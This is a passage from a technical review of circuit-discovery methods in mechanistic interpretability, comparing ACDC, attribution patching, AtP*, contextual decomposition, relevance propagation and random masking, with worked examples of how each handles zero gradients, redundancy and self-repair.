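KL(model ‖ circuit without the edge) − KL(model ‖ current circuit) < τ

where τ is a threshold that the researcher chooses. Deleted edges keep their corrupted values for the rest of the search. On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

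The zero gradient of KL divergence isn't a problem here, because the first test starts from a divergence of 0 and any patch that changes the output raises it. Conmy and colleagues recommended KL divergence because it is general and because the alternatives made the search unstable. In one run of an early version, the circuit's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0. A rule for matching the full model's logit difference would keep a helpful component when the circuit's logit difference is below the target but discard the same component when it is above the target.

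ACDC tests each edge with its earlier deletions still in place, so its results can depend on the order of the tests. In the two-component example, patching either component alone raises the KL divergence by 0.168, so ACDC keeps both at a threshold of 0.1. At a threshold of 0.3, it deletes whichever component it tests first. Deleting the second would raise the divergence by a further 0.661, so ACDC keeps it. Conmy and colleagues found that the order affected their results on one task.

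### What exhaustive patching costs

*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) points out that every test takes a forward pass. Testing all 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small therefore takes 32,491 passes for each prompt, compared with three for attribution patching. Syed and colleagues patched every edge individually only in the small docstring model, because doing so in GPT-2 small required too much compute for them. The number of edges grows at most with the square of the number of components, so they overstate the problem when they describe the number of passes that ACDC needs as growing exponentially with the number of components.

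Patching all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small takes 144 passes, so a researcher who works at that level may not need an estimate at all. Neurons are far more numerous. Chinchilla 70B, a 2022 language model, has about 2.6 million of them, and each one is tested separately at every token. Kramár and colleagues therefore count 2.7 billion to test on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. At a thousand passes a second, measuring them all would take a month for a single pair of prompts.

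Patching components in groups reduces the number of forward passes without using gradients. A researcher can patch large blocks, then split up only those with large effects. If a single neuron in Chinchilla mattered, repeatedly splitting the candidates into three groups would find it in about 60 passes. In practice, many neurons matter, and opposite effects within a block can cancel out. Kramár and colleagues found that patching in groups beat patching components one by one in random order, but attribution patching followed by real patches beat both. They recommend considering groups when the components are whole layers, for which gradient estimates may be poor, and patching each layer separately would still take too many passes.

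### Zeros from patching one component at a time

Real patches can also give zero for components that matter. In the two-component example, removing *a* or *b* alone has no effect on accuracy, although removing both flips the answer. Each measurement is correct, but a researcher who kept only components with nonzero effects would discard everything that produces the answer.

The model still gives the right answer here as long as *a* or *b* is present, so it acts as a logical OR gate. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on a one-layer transformer with the same structure. Its output was 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), where x and y are the outputs of two heads and both are normally 1. ACDC deleted the first head it tested and then had to keep the second, while their gradient score kept neither. Testing edges in sequence therefore always keeps one input to the OR gate but omits the other.

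Patching clean activations into the corrupted run detects both inputs to an OR gate but misses the inputs to an AND gate, as in Nanda's example of a behaviour that requires both A and B. Also patching corrupted activations into the clean run covers both of these cases, but other cases can still be missed. Suppose three components each contribute 1.5 on the clean run and 0 on the corrupted run, and the gap is their sum minus 2.25. The right answer then requires at least two of the components. Removing one from the clean run doesn't change the answer, and neither does restoring one in the corrupted run, so all three score zero in both directions.

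Averaging over prompts helps when a patch has zero effect on a single prompt because it doesn't push the gap across a threshold. Suppose the clean gap is spread evenly from 0 to 4 across a set of prompts, and patching *a* always lowers it by 1.5. The patch then flips the answer on the 37.5% of prompts whose gap was below 1.5, so average accuracy falls by 0.375. The gradient of average accuracy is still zero, so averaging helps only when the researcher runs real patches. If the model is so confident that every clean gap is above 1.5, the average effect is zero however many prompts the researcher adds.

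The more general reply is to patch components in sets, but the number of possible sets grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, 487,344 sets of three heads, and more than 500 million pairs of edges. A researcher needs a way to choose which sets to try, such as starting from a partial circuit or using random masks over many components.

### Self-repair

Redundancy also occurs in real models. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that ablating one attention layer (removing its contribution) led another layer to compensate. Researchers call this self-repair. It occurred even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables units during training and so might encourage a model to develop backups.

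The best-known case is in GPT-2 small's circuit for the indirect-object task, where three "name mover" heads copy the correct name to the output. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three, and the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The direct contribution of eight backup heads had risen from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers removed the name movers and held the backups at their normal outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. The effect of removing all eleven heads was 1.9 times the sum of their individual effects.

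Logit difference has no threshold, so the small effects here come from the network, not the metric. Averaging over prompts doesn't help if the same backup components take over every time.

Gong and colleagues also prove that a backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in the intact model. For example, if the output is the larger of two numbers, x = 2 and y = 1, removing y leaves the output at 2, and the slope with respect to y is 0, just as for a component with no connection to the output. Once x is gone, removing y lowers the output from 1 to 0. No score based only on a component's activation, slope and individual effect in the intact model can detect this backup role, whether the researcher estimates or measures the effect.

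Their method, CoAx, therefore measures each head's effect twice, once with the name movers present and once with them removed, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows. The table shows how well different scores separated the eight known backups from the other heads. An area of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance.

| Score | Uses gradients? | Compares the model with and without the name movers? | Area under the curve |
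|---|---|---|---|
| Ablating each head alone | No | No | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching | Yes | No | 0.650 |
| EAP-IG | Yes | No | 0.581 |
| Attribution patching corrected for cancellation | Yes | No | 0.665 |
| CoAx | No | Yes | 0.941 |
| Attribution patching corrected for cancellation, computed twice | Yes | Yes | 0.938 |

In the intact model, measuring the effects of real ablations gave no advantage over estimating them with gradients. Removing the name movers first produced the large improvement, and the gradient version benefited almost as much as the one that used real ablations. Self-repair is therefore a reason to intervene on sets of components, but not in itself a reason to give up gradients.

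CoAx requires the researcher to know which heads to remove first. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the area fell to about 0.40. They compared CoAx scores with measured repair in 12 further tests covering four kinds of head. The correlation was positive in 11 but averaged only 0.12, so the method may work less well outside this circuit.

Other researchers doubt that the compensating components are dormant to begin with. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied four models that judge whether a statement is true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the strength λ of these neurons' signal, from 1 in the clean run through 0 (no signal) to −1 (the signal for the opposite answer). They then measured the contribution E of other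 neurons and directions further on in the model. The results fitted a straight line:

E = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the core neurons, and γ is a fixed slope. Of 81 neurons and directions tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative slope a counterweight. It opposes the core neurons all the time, and removing the core's signal removes that opposition. When they weakened and then reversed the core's signal, one neuron's contribution in Gemma-2-9B went from −2.1 to +3.9. A backup that switches on only when needed would instead produce a flat stretch followed by a rise.

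The lines also predicted held-out measurements at intermediate strengths, although the researchers acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit as well. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes a similarly gradual response in Pythia-410M, where the net backup response grew as ten retrieval heads were removed one at a time.

If this account is right, many compensating components should be detectable in the intact model, because a counterweight's effect there is own + γ, which is zero only when the two terms cancel. The backups in GPT-2 small partly fit this account, since they already contributed 0.57 before anyone removed the name movers. But the scores from the intact model ranked them only slightly better than chance, so a nonzero effect may be too small to stand out.

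### AtP*: correct the gradient, then patch

Kramár and colleagues propose a compromise called AtP*. It corrects attribution patching's estimates in two places and uses real patches to check the components that score highest.

The first correction is for saturated attention. For each query and key, AtP* computes the attention weights that the patch would produce, then multiplies the change in the weights by the metric's gradient with respect to them. For the head whose score gap goes from 6 to −6, this gives the exact fall in the attention weight and raises the estimated fall in the logit difference from 0.09 to 2.99. Patching one key changes only one score for each query and leaves the other weights in the same proportions to each other, so a short formula gives all the new weights. Correcting every query and key takes less computation than two forward passes.

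The second correction, GradDrop, deals with cancellation. It repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time setting that layer's gradients to zero, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. For the component with estimated direct and indirect effects of 5.35 and −5.35, suppose the whole indirect effect passes through one layer of a 12-layer model. Zeroing that layer's gradients gives an estimate of 5.35, and zeroing any other layer's gives 0. With Kramár and colleagues' scaling, the average is 0.49. This is still a poor estimate of the true effect, which is 1, but it is large enough that the component might be checked.

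AtP* then patches components directly, in decreasing order of their scores. Kramár and colleagues also patch random subsets of the remaining components to calculate an upper limit on the largest effect this might have missed.

They tested the method on Pythia-12B with a prompt in which the model names the country that Barcelona is in, and a corrupted prompt about Beijing. The softmax correction removed most of the false negatives among queries and keys. GradDrop made the most difference to the neurons that attribution patching had most seriously underestimated. The researchers also counted the passes needed to find the most important components, including those spent on estimates. Methods based on attribution patching did better than every alternative they tried, even for two unrelated prompts. AtP* still missed a small minority of components.

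These tests measured how well AtP* ranks components, not how accurately it estimates their effects. AtP* also did notably worse on the indirect-object task when the researchers patched clean activations into the corrupted run, and they could not satisfactorily explain why. They recommend the full method for a single pair of prompts. For many prompts, they recommend only the softmax correction for attention, and ordinary attribution patching for neurons.

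AtP* doesn't help when the zero comes from the metric. With KL divergence or accuracy, the gradient with respect to the attention weights is also zero, so multiplying it by the exact change in the weights still gives zero. A researcher who cares about either metric could rank the candidates by the gradient of log-probability and use KL divergence or accuracy only for the real patches.

The softmax correction also gives zero wherever patching a single position has no effect, including when two positions hold the same information. In *GIM*, Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of redundancy in Llama-3.2 1B. Removing the two largest attention scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

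Syed and colleagues combined the two approaches by using attribution patching to discard most of the docstring model's edges and then running ACDC on the rest. This recovered the known circuit better than attribution patching alone. However, ACDC can't recover an edge with a false zero, because attribution patching has already removed it.

### Calibrating the estimates with a few patches

Checking a component with a real patch normally corrects only that component's score. Zhang and colleagues, in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, also use the measured errors to adjust the scores of components they haven't patched. Their method, GUIDED-AP, relies on two patterns. On a single prompt, many components have errors of the same sign, and a component tends to have similar errors across prompts for the same task.

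For a single prompt, the researchers made 256 real measurements in each layer of MLP neurons. They used some to measure a representative sample, added the sample's median error to the estimate for every unmeasured neuron, and used the rest to check the highest-scoring neurons. In Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, this reduced the average error by 17–26% compared with using the same computing time only to check the highest-scoring neurons. Both approaches found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so the gain was in the accuracy of the many smaller effects. The sample has to be representative. When the researchers used the median error of the highest-scoring neurons instead, the error almost doubled on two of the three tasks.

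GUIDED-AP learns a separate correction for each component over many prompts. In two Qwen models, this reduced the error in average effects on a factual-completion task by 75–79%. On the indirect-object task, however, it raised one model's error by 52%. Where the correction helped, the researchers projected that it would take 500 to 2,700 prompts to save as much computation as learning the correction required.

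All of this assumes that the gradient carries some information. Zhang and colleagues used logit difference, and averaging the same real measurements without the gradient estimates gave 6 to 15 times as much error. With KL divergence on the clean run, every gradient estimate is zero, so every measured error equals the component's whole effect. On a single prompt, GUIDED-AP would give all the unmeasured components the same score. Over many prompts, its corrected averages would be the plain averages of the real measurements.

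## The case for decomposing the forward pass

The approaches so far either differentiate the metric or rerun the model with something changed. Decomposition methods instead split each activation from an ordinary run into a part that came from a chosen source and a part that came from everything else. Researchers can inspect the additions and multiplications that produce the model's output, so supporters of this approach argue that researchers can read a component's contribution from them.

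### Direct logit attribution

The simplest version relies on the fact that the residual stream is a sum. To get the logit difference, the model rescales the final stream and takes its dot product with a fixed vector u, which is the unembedding vector for the right answer minus the one for the wrong answer. Multiplying a sum by something is the same as multiplying each term. If a head added the vector h to the stream at the last position, and the final normalisation divided the stream by s, the head's share of the logit difference is

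score = h · u / s

The scores of all the components, plus the contributions of the original token vector and any constants, add up exactly to the logit difference. In the two-component example, the gap of 2 splits into 1.5 from *a*, 1.5 from *b* and −1 from the constant. The calculation never uses the gradient of KL divergence or accuracy, so it doesn't matter that those gradients are zero.

However, the calculation explains the logit gap, not KL divergence or accuracy. Direct logit attribution avoids the zero gradient as switching to logit difference does, by using a target that is linear in the logits. For a linear function, splitting up the value and multiplying each input by its gradient are the same calculation, and u/s is the gradient of the logit difference with s held fixed.

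The method also misses what later layers do with a component's output, which makes it less informative for early layers, as *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) points out. In the earlier example of a component with a direct effect of 5.35 and an indirect effect of −4.35, the score would be 5.35, although patching the component changes the metric by only 1. A head that matters only because its output affects where later heads attend could score zero. To include such effects, a method has to carry the split through the later layers.

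### Contextual decomposition for transformers

Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, do this with a method called CD-T. They adapted it from a technique that Murdoch and colleagues developed in 2018 for LSTMs, an older type of neural network for language. After choosing a source, such as one attention head, CD-T writes every later activation x as a sum:

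x = β + γ

The relevant part β is due to the source, and the irrelevant part γ is the rest. Each operation in the network needs a rule that turns the β and γ of its input into the β and γ of its output. The general principle is to write out the operation's formula and put the terms that depend only on β into the new β. Everything else, including any term that depends on both, goes into the new γ.

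A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix W and adds a bias b. The two products Wβ and Wγ are easy to assign, but the bias belongs to neither part. CD-T shares it out in proportion to their sizes:

β_out = Wβ + b · |Wβ| / (|Wβ| + |Wγ|)

γ_out = Wγ + b · |Wγ| / (|Wβ| + |Wγ|)

If *a* is the source in the two-component example and the −1 is treated as a bias, the relevant and irrelevant parts are both 1.5 before the bias. Because they are equal, CD-T assigns half of the bias to each, and the gap of 2 splits into 1 and 1. Direct logit attribution scored *a* at 1.5, and patching *a* causes a drop of the same size. The difference between 1 and 1.5 comes entirely from how CD-T divides the bias.

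In an attention head, the linear rule gives the relevant parts of the queries, keys and values. With d as the length of a key vector, CD-T then computes

relevant scores = β_key · β_query / √d

relevant weights = softmax(relevant scores)

relevant output = relevant weights × β_value

At each of these steps, the irrelevant part is the actual value minus the relevant part.

The split at the source is also a choice. Hsu and colleagues set γ to the head's average activation over a reference set of prompts, and β to the head's activation minus that average. For the indirect-object task, they use the random-name prompts from Wang and colleagues as the reference set. Only the head's deviation from its average therefore counts as relevant, much as replacing a head's output with its average tests only that deviation.

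CD-T builds a circuit by working backwards from the output:

1. Take the model's output as the target.
2. For each head upstream of the target, split its activation, carry the split forward to the target and compute a relevance score.
3. Add the highest-scoring heads to the circuit.
4. Try deleting heads from the circuit one at a time, and drop any head whose deletion raises the circuit's metric.
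5. Make the newly selected heads the targets and repeat, until the circuit's metric is close to the full model's or stops improving.

When the target is the output, the relevance score is usually the task's metric evaluated on β alone. There is no task metric for the inside of the network, so when the targets are other heads, CD-T compares the sizes of the two parts:

relevance = Σ ‖β‖₁ / ‖γ‖₁, summed over the targets

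Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries.

### Why a zero metric gradient does no harm

CD-T never differentiates the metric, so it does not use the metric's slope at the clean run. In the first round it evaluates the metric on β, in later rounds it uses the size ratio instead, and in the deletion step it compares the metric's values before and after a change.

A researcher could therefore use KL divergence, for example by comparing the clean output with the output that γ alone would give. In the two-component example, removing the relevant part of *a* leaves a gap of 1, which gives a KL divergence of 0.067, whereas attribution patching gave 0. The true effect of patching *a* is 0.168. The estimate would match this exactly if γ kept the whole bias, because the remaining gap would then be 0.5.

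Accuracy is harder to handle. When evaluated on β, it is 1 if the relevant part of the gap is positive and 0 otherwise. Both *a* and *b* would score 1, but so would a component that contributed only 0.001 to the gap, because a threshold discards the size of a contribution even in methods that don't use gradients.

### How well CD-T recovers known circuits

Hsu and colleagues tested CD-T on indirect-object identification and the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, and on the docstring task in a small four-layer model. They measured how well it recovered the attention heads in circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand. Its area under the curve averaged 0.97 across the three tasks. CD-T took seconds, whereas ACDC often took hours and did no better on any task. Attribution patching was about as fast as CD-T but slightly less accurate on the two GPT-2 tasks.

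CD-T was especially good at finding heads that the other methods tend to miss, such as backup name movers and heads that work against the right answer. In a second test, the researchers added heads in order of score and measured the circuit's faithfulness as it grew. CD-T reached a faithfulness of 1 with fewer heads than attribution patching on all three tasks, although the hand-built circuits were better than both at the same size.

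A third test compared the circuits with randomly chosen ones. Each CD-T circuit was more faithful than at least 80% of random circuits, even when the random ones contained up to about 60% of the model. The paper's abstract calls the circuits "80% more faithful", which is a different and much stronger claim.

None of these tests isolates the zero-gradient problem. According to the paper's appendix, the metric was logit difference for the indirect-object task and the difference between two sums of probabilities for the greater-than task. For the docstring task, it was the logit of the right variable name minus the highest logit among the other names in the function. All three generally have nonzero gradients on the clean run. The results therefore show that CD-T competes well with attribution patching when the metric has a nonzero gradient, but they don't show how CD-T performs when the gradient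 is zero.

The comparison also leaves out EAP-IG, which averages gradients along a path. Hsu and colleagues omitted it because it performs about as well as attribution patching on these tasks and takes longer. That is roughly true of the indirect-object task with logit difference, but Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG did better on that task with KL divergence, the case where someone would need an alternative to attribution patching.

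Hsu and colleagues estimate that carrying one split forward takes about as much computation as a forward pass, and each round does this for every upstream head. One round on GPT-2 small therefore takes about as much computation as patching all 144 heads once. The paper's speed comparison doesn't include that simpler procedure.

The docstring results show that a circuit can keep most of the full model's average margin, a smooth metric, and still lose many of the correct answers. On prompts that the full model always answers correctly, its average margin was 3.661. The CD-T circuit had an average margin of 3.235 but answered only 57% of those prompts correctly. The hand-built circuit had a margin of 2.884 and answered 54% correctly. This happens partly because the metric considers only the variable names in the function, while the model can choose any token.

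### Exact sums and chosen splits

Hsu and colleagues say that CD-T uses decomposition equations "with no approximations". This is true in that β and γ always add up to the model's real activation. But the equations define γ as the activation minus β, so the sum would be exact for any β, even a random one. The exact sum is therefore not evidence that β measures the source's contribution.

Consider a ReLU neuron whose input is 2 from the source and −1 from everything else, so that its output is 1. There are several reasonable ways to divide that output:

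| Rule | Credit to the source | Credit to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| What the source would produce alone | 2 | −1 |
| What disappears if the source is removed | 1 | 0 |
| Average of the two | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Each row adds up to 1. CD-T's general principle corresponds to the first row, while activation patching measures the second. The two can differ greatly when the source works by interacting with something else. If an operation multiplies β by γ, no term depends on β alone, so the source gets no credit even though removing it would make the product zero.

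Attention contains this kind of product. Suppose a source writes only at the last position and changes that position's query, while the head copies information from earlier positions. The source hasn't changed the values at those positions, so β_value is zero there. The relevant output, which is the relevant weights times β_value, is therefore also zero, and the linear rule gives it no share of any bias. The whole effect of redirecting the head's attention goes into γ.

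In the earlier example of a head that attends to two positions, changing the score gap from 6 to −6 lowers the logit difference by 2.99. If the source caused that change through the query, its relevant contribution through the head would still be exactly zero. Neither the gradient nor the metric causes this false zero. The same happens if a source affects only the keys.

This matters for the indirect-object circuit because Wang and colleagues found that one group of heads, the S-inhibition heads, work mainly by changing the name movers' queries. Hsu and colleagues found these heads when they scored relevance to the name movers at the last position, along with some others that looked about as relevant. Under the published equations, that signal can't have come through the queries alone. The name movers can also attend to the last position, where the S-inhibition heads change the value. CD-T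 therefore seems to have found the right heads by measuring their effect on values, though they act mainly through queries.

CD-T has a different problem with a source that acts only through the values. The source's relevant queries and keys are zero, so all the relevant attention scores are zero, and the softmax turns them into equal weights. If the head puts 99.75% of its attention on the source's position, CD-T computes the source's contribution as though the weight were 50% with two visible positions, or about 7% with fifteen. A term that depends only on β is therefore not necessarily caused by β, because the softmax gives nonzero weights even when all its inputs are zero.

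Flat units can produce false zeros as well. One example is the OR gate that Conmy and colleagues used to test ACDC, 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), with x = y = 1. If x is the source, the linear rule splits the ReLU's input of −1 into two parts of −0.5. Both parts are negative, so the ReLU turns them into 0. The output of 1 then comes entirely from the final constant, and the rule for sharing that constant would require dividing 0 by 0.

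Hsu and colleagues make further adjustments by hand. When β and γ have opposite signs at some entry of a vector, they replace one with the sum and set the other to 0, which keeps the numbers stable over many layers. They also divide each head's relevance by the average for its layer, because typical scores differ between layers. They choose how many heads to keep in each round, and say they haven't found one rule that works in every case.

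The size ratio also has no sign, so a head that strongly opposes the right answer can get the same relevance as one that strongly supports it. This helps CD-T find opposing heads, but determining which way a head pushes requires a separate check. The deletion step tends to remove opposing heads, since dropping one usually raises the metric. Hsu and colleagues say that they sometimes skipped this step or simply removed the heads with the smallest effects.

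Another decomposition method, *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), holds the attention weights at their actual values and multiplies them by each part of the value vectors. This gives the correct credit to a source that acts only through the values, but a source that acts only through the queries still gets none because the weights are held fixed.

DePass divides each MLP neuron's output among the parts using a softmax over their contributions to the neuron's input. If one part contributes 2 and another contributes −1, they receive 95% and 5% of the output, although the second part made the neuron less active. If the second part contributes 0 instead, it receives 12%. The parts still add up exactly to the logit.

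A DePass experiment also combines a linear target with a discrete metric. Hong and colleagues gave models factual questions along with misleading statements. They trained a probe, a direction in the model's hidden state that separates true from untrue statements, and used DePass to trace the "untrue" signal back to tokens in the prompt. Masking the tokens that contributed most to that signal raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy on one dataset from 10% to 43%, compared with 26% for an earlier masking method. On a second dataset, the earlier method did better for two of the six models. The researchers used accuracy only to test the result, so its zero gradient didn't matter.

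Researchers who agree on a decomposition can still disagree about how to turn it into scores. Earlier work rewrote an attention block's output as a sum of vectors, one for each input token, plus constants, and scored each token by the length of its vector. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) uses the same decomposition but scores each token by how close its vector is to the output. In one dimension, if two tokens contribute 5 and −2 to an output of 3, scoring by length gives them 71% and 29% of the credit, while scoring by closeness gives them 100% and 0%.

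### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) runs a similar calculation backwards. It starts with an output value, usually a logit, as the total relevance. It then passes the relevance back one layer at a time, giving each input a share in proportion to its contribution. In the two-component example, *a* contributed 1.5 to a gap of 2, so it receives three quarters of the relevance, or 1.5. As in direct logit attribution, *b* also gets 1.5 and the constant gets −1. Because each step only divides the relevance, the total should stay the same in every layer, a property called conservation.

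*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri et al., 2025) shows that LRP can run as an ordinary backward pass with a few slopes replaced, after which the result is multiplied by the activation. An activation function g has one input and one output, so it passes all its relevance back to that input, and the ratio g(x)/x replaces the slope g′(x). "Modified-gradient" is therefore a more accurate name for these methods than "gradient-free".

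The ratio can be nonzero where the slope is zero. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which Sundararajan and colleagues used to illustrate saturation, has an output of 1 and a slope of 0 at x = 2. If LRP treats the whole function as one activation, the ratio is 0.5 and x gets a score of 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is correct. But if LRP works through the same function one operation at a time, the ReLU's output is 0 and receives no relevance, so all the credit goes to the constant 1 and x scores 0.

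The ratio doesn't help with an inactive neuron either. For a GELU neuron with an input of −3, the ratio is only 0.001. If a patch raises the input to 2, the output rises by 1.96, but the ratio predicts a rise of 0.007.

Attention needs extra rules because it multiplies attention weights by values, and both depend on the input. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identifies attention heads and layer normalisation as the main reasons gradients give unreliable explanations of Transformers. Its rules treat the attention weights and the normalisation's scaling factor as constants, so relevance flows back through the values but not through the queries and keys.

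*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi et al., 2024) also sends relevance through the attention weights. Its rule for products splits relevance equally between the weights and the values. To carry relevance from the weights to the attention scores, it uses a first-order Taylor expansion of the softmax, which amounts to multiplying each score by the ordinary gradient. For the head with a score gap of 6, that gradient is still only 0.0025. AttnLRP can therefore assign credit to queries and keys, but it assigns very little when the head is saturated.

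Achtibat and colleagues also argue that the softmax shouldn't conserve relevance among its inputs, because it produces equal nonzero weights even when every input is zero. They treat this default output as a kind of bias that absorbs some of the relevance. According to *Revisiting LRP*, conservation also fails because earlier rules for transformers don't account for the encoding of token positions.

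LRP multiplies its modified gradient by the activation itself, so its scores measure contributions relative to zero. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, multiply it by the difference between the two runs instead. If ρ is the modified gradient and δ is the activation difference, the score is

score = δ · ρ

RelP is attribution patching with one term replaced, and it needs the same three passes. It treats the attention weights and the normalisation factor as constants and divides the relevance equally at multiplicative gates. GELU multiplies its input x by Φ(x), the fraction of a standard normal distribution below x, and RelP treats Φ(x) as a constant too.

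On 100 indirect-object prompts, RelP's scores matched activation patching much better than attribution patching's did for some components. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The gains were also large for the residual stream, where Nanda says layer normalisation disrupts the linear approximation. They were smaller for attention head outputs, perhaps partly because holding attention weights constant hides any effect a head has on where later heads attend. The metric was logit difference, which has a nonzero gradient, so the results show that modified slopes can reduce errors that arise inside the network but do not show that they help when the metric's own gradient is zero.

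GIM, which Edin and colleagues designed for redundancy inside attention, lets the attention weights vary but changes the slope of the softmax. It leaves the forward pass unchanged. In the backward pass, it recomputes the weights after dividing the attention scores by a "temperature" of 2, which makes the weights more even. For the saturated head, this reduces the score gap from 6 to 3, where the slope is 0.045 instead of 0.0025. Multiplying this slope by the change of 12 in the gap gives an estimated fall in the attention weight of 0.54, or 0.27 if the calculation also divides the slope by the temperature. The ordinary gradient gives 0.03, and the true fall is 0.995.

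Raising the temperature also increases the scores of redundant positions. In the earlier example, two equally weighted positions hold the same information. Suppose the third position's score is 6 lower. A higher temperature gives the third position more weight, so the model seems to lose more when attention moves away from either of the first two. The slope for each grows by a factor of about 10 or 20, again depending on whether the calculation divides by the temperature.

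Edin and colleagues defend this with the example of a firing squad. If two soldiers fire at once and either shot would have been fatal, both are responsible, even though removing one shot would not have saved the prisoner. They don't extend this reasoning to components that start contributing only after another fails. On this account, GIM is meant to estimate something other than the effect of a single patch.

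Like AttnLRP, GIM also treats the normalisation factor as constant and divides the gradient by 2 at products. These two changes substantially improved faithfulness in every model tested, and the temperature adjustment improved it further in most. The researchers aren't sure that the adjustment works by correcting for redundancy. The adjustment sometimes made the scores less faithful in one small Qwen model, and they could not explain why.

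Jantsch and colleagues' method depends explicitly on weights that the researcher chooses. It starts from the answer's unembedding vector and works out, layer by layer, what a component would have to write to raise that answer's logit. At each attention head, it adds up routes through the queries, keys and values, which they weighted 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. In their tests, scores for input tokens were best when 50–70% of the weight went to the value routes, which carry content, whereas scores for heads and neurons were best at about 20%, so they chose an even balance as a compromise.

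With these weights, the scores agreed fairly well with the effects of real patches on the indirect-object task in Llama-3.1-8B. The correlation was 0.80 across the model's 1,024 heads, and 14 of the top 20 heads were the same.

The table compares how these methods handle a component that acts only through a head's queries.

| Method | Treatment of the attention weights | Credit that the component gets through the head |
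|---|---|---|
| CD-T | Recomputed from the relevant parts alone | Zero |
| DePass | Constant | Zero |
| *XAI for Transformers* and RelP | Constant | Zero |
| AttnLRP | Ordinary softmax slope | Close to zero if the head is saturated |
| Layer-wise target propagation | Ordinary softmax slope, with a chosen weight for queries | Close to zero if the head is saturated |
| GIM | Softmax slope at a higher temperature | Larger, but still an estimate |

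All the backward methods in the table normally start from a logit or a difference between logits. Jantsch and colleagues say they start there because the gradient of the final softmax vanishes when the model is very confident. KL divergence on the clean run would be a worse starting point because its value and gradient are both zero. There would be no relevance to pass back, and no change to the rules inside the network could create any.

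Accuracy is 1 on the clean run, so LRP could in principle pass that 1 straight back to the logit gap. In the two-component example, *a* and *b* would get 0.75 each and the constant would get −0.5. Each value is that term's share of the logit gap, divided by 2, and doesn't show how close the model is to changing its answer.

The starting point also determines which components can receive credit. If relevance starts from the right answer's logit alone, a component that makes that answer more probable only by lowering the logits of competing answers scores zero. Starting from the logit difference includes this effect, but only for the one competitor in the metric.

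### The comparison with leave-one-out

You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, tested whether relevance scores match what happens when someone removes each input and measures the change in the output. They first show that AttnLRP's equal division at products depends on how the computer groups the multiplication. Suppose the output is 2 × 3 × 4 = 24:

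| Calculation | Score for 2 | Score for 3 | Score for 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP on (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| LRP on 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Setting each number to zero | 24 | 24 | 24 |

The ordinary gradient times the input also gives 24 for each number, which matches the effect of removing it. These three scores add up to 72, but the output is 24. No method's scores could both match the effects of removal and add up to the output here, because removing any one factor reduces the product to zero.

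The researchers then trained two small networks on images of handwritten digits. The networks computed the same function but grouped their matrix multiplications differently. AttnLRP's scores for the two networks correlated at 0.79 with each other but hardly at all with leave-one-out scores (0.07 and −0.07). Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both networks, as it should, but these correlated at −0.37 with leave-one-out scores. A method can therefore give equivalent networks the same scores and still fail to predict the effect of removing an input.

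You et al. compared AttnLRP with the simpler rule that treats attention weights as constants, using BERT, an older transformer. On short film reviews, the simpler rule's correlation with leave-one-out was 0.52, against 0.22 for AttnLRP. On long reviews, the two were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. Most of the benefit came from holding the weights constant in the middle and later layers. They conclude that passing relevance through the softmax is a major source of error. But when they removed words in order of relevance instead of one at a time, AttnLRP did slightly better on the short reviews.

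This result doesn't show that attention weights can safely be treated as constant when finding circuits. You et al. scored input words, which supply values as well as queries and keys, so a word can get credit even when a method ignores its effect on attention. A head that acts only through later queries would get none. Leave-one-out also gives zero to each of two redundant words, as activation patching does with redundant components, so some disagreement with leave-one-out may reflect a different definition of importance rather than an error.

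## The case for learned masks and random sampling

Methods that need the metric's gradient don't work for accuracy or judges' verdicts, and patching components one at a time misses those that can substitute for each other. Another approach is to remove many components at once, chosen at random, and average the metric over the random choices. This average changes smoothly with the probability of keeping each component, even if the metric changes only in jumps, so researchers can use the average's gradient.

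### How random removal smooths a step function

In the two-component example, suppose *a* keeps its clean value of 1.5 with probability pa and otherwise takes its corrupted value of 0. Do the same for *b*, independently, with probability pb. The model gives the right answer unless both components are missing, so

expected accuracy = 1 − (1 − pa)(1 − pb)

The slope of this with respect to pa is 1 − pb. If *b* is present half the time, the slope is 0.5, although accuracy itself has no useful slope anywhere.

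Integrated gradients fails on accuracy because it shrinks both components together, and accuracy is flat along that path except where it jumps. Random removal produces gaps of 2, 0.5, 0.5 and −1. Changing pa affects only how often each gap occurs, so the average always changes smoothly. The same holds if the metric is a judge's yes or no.

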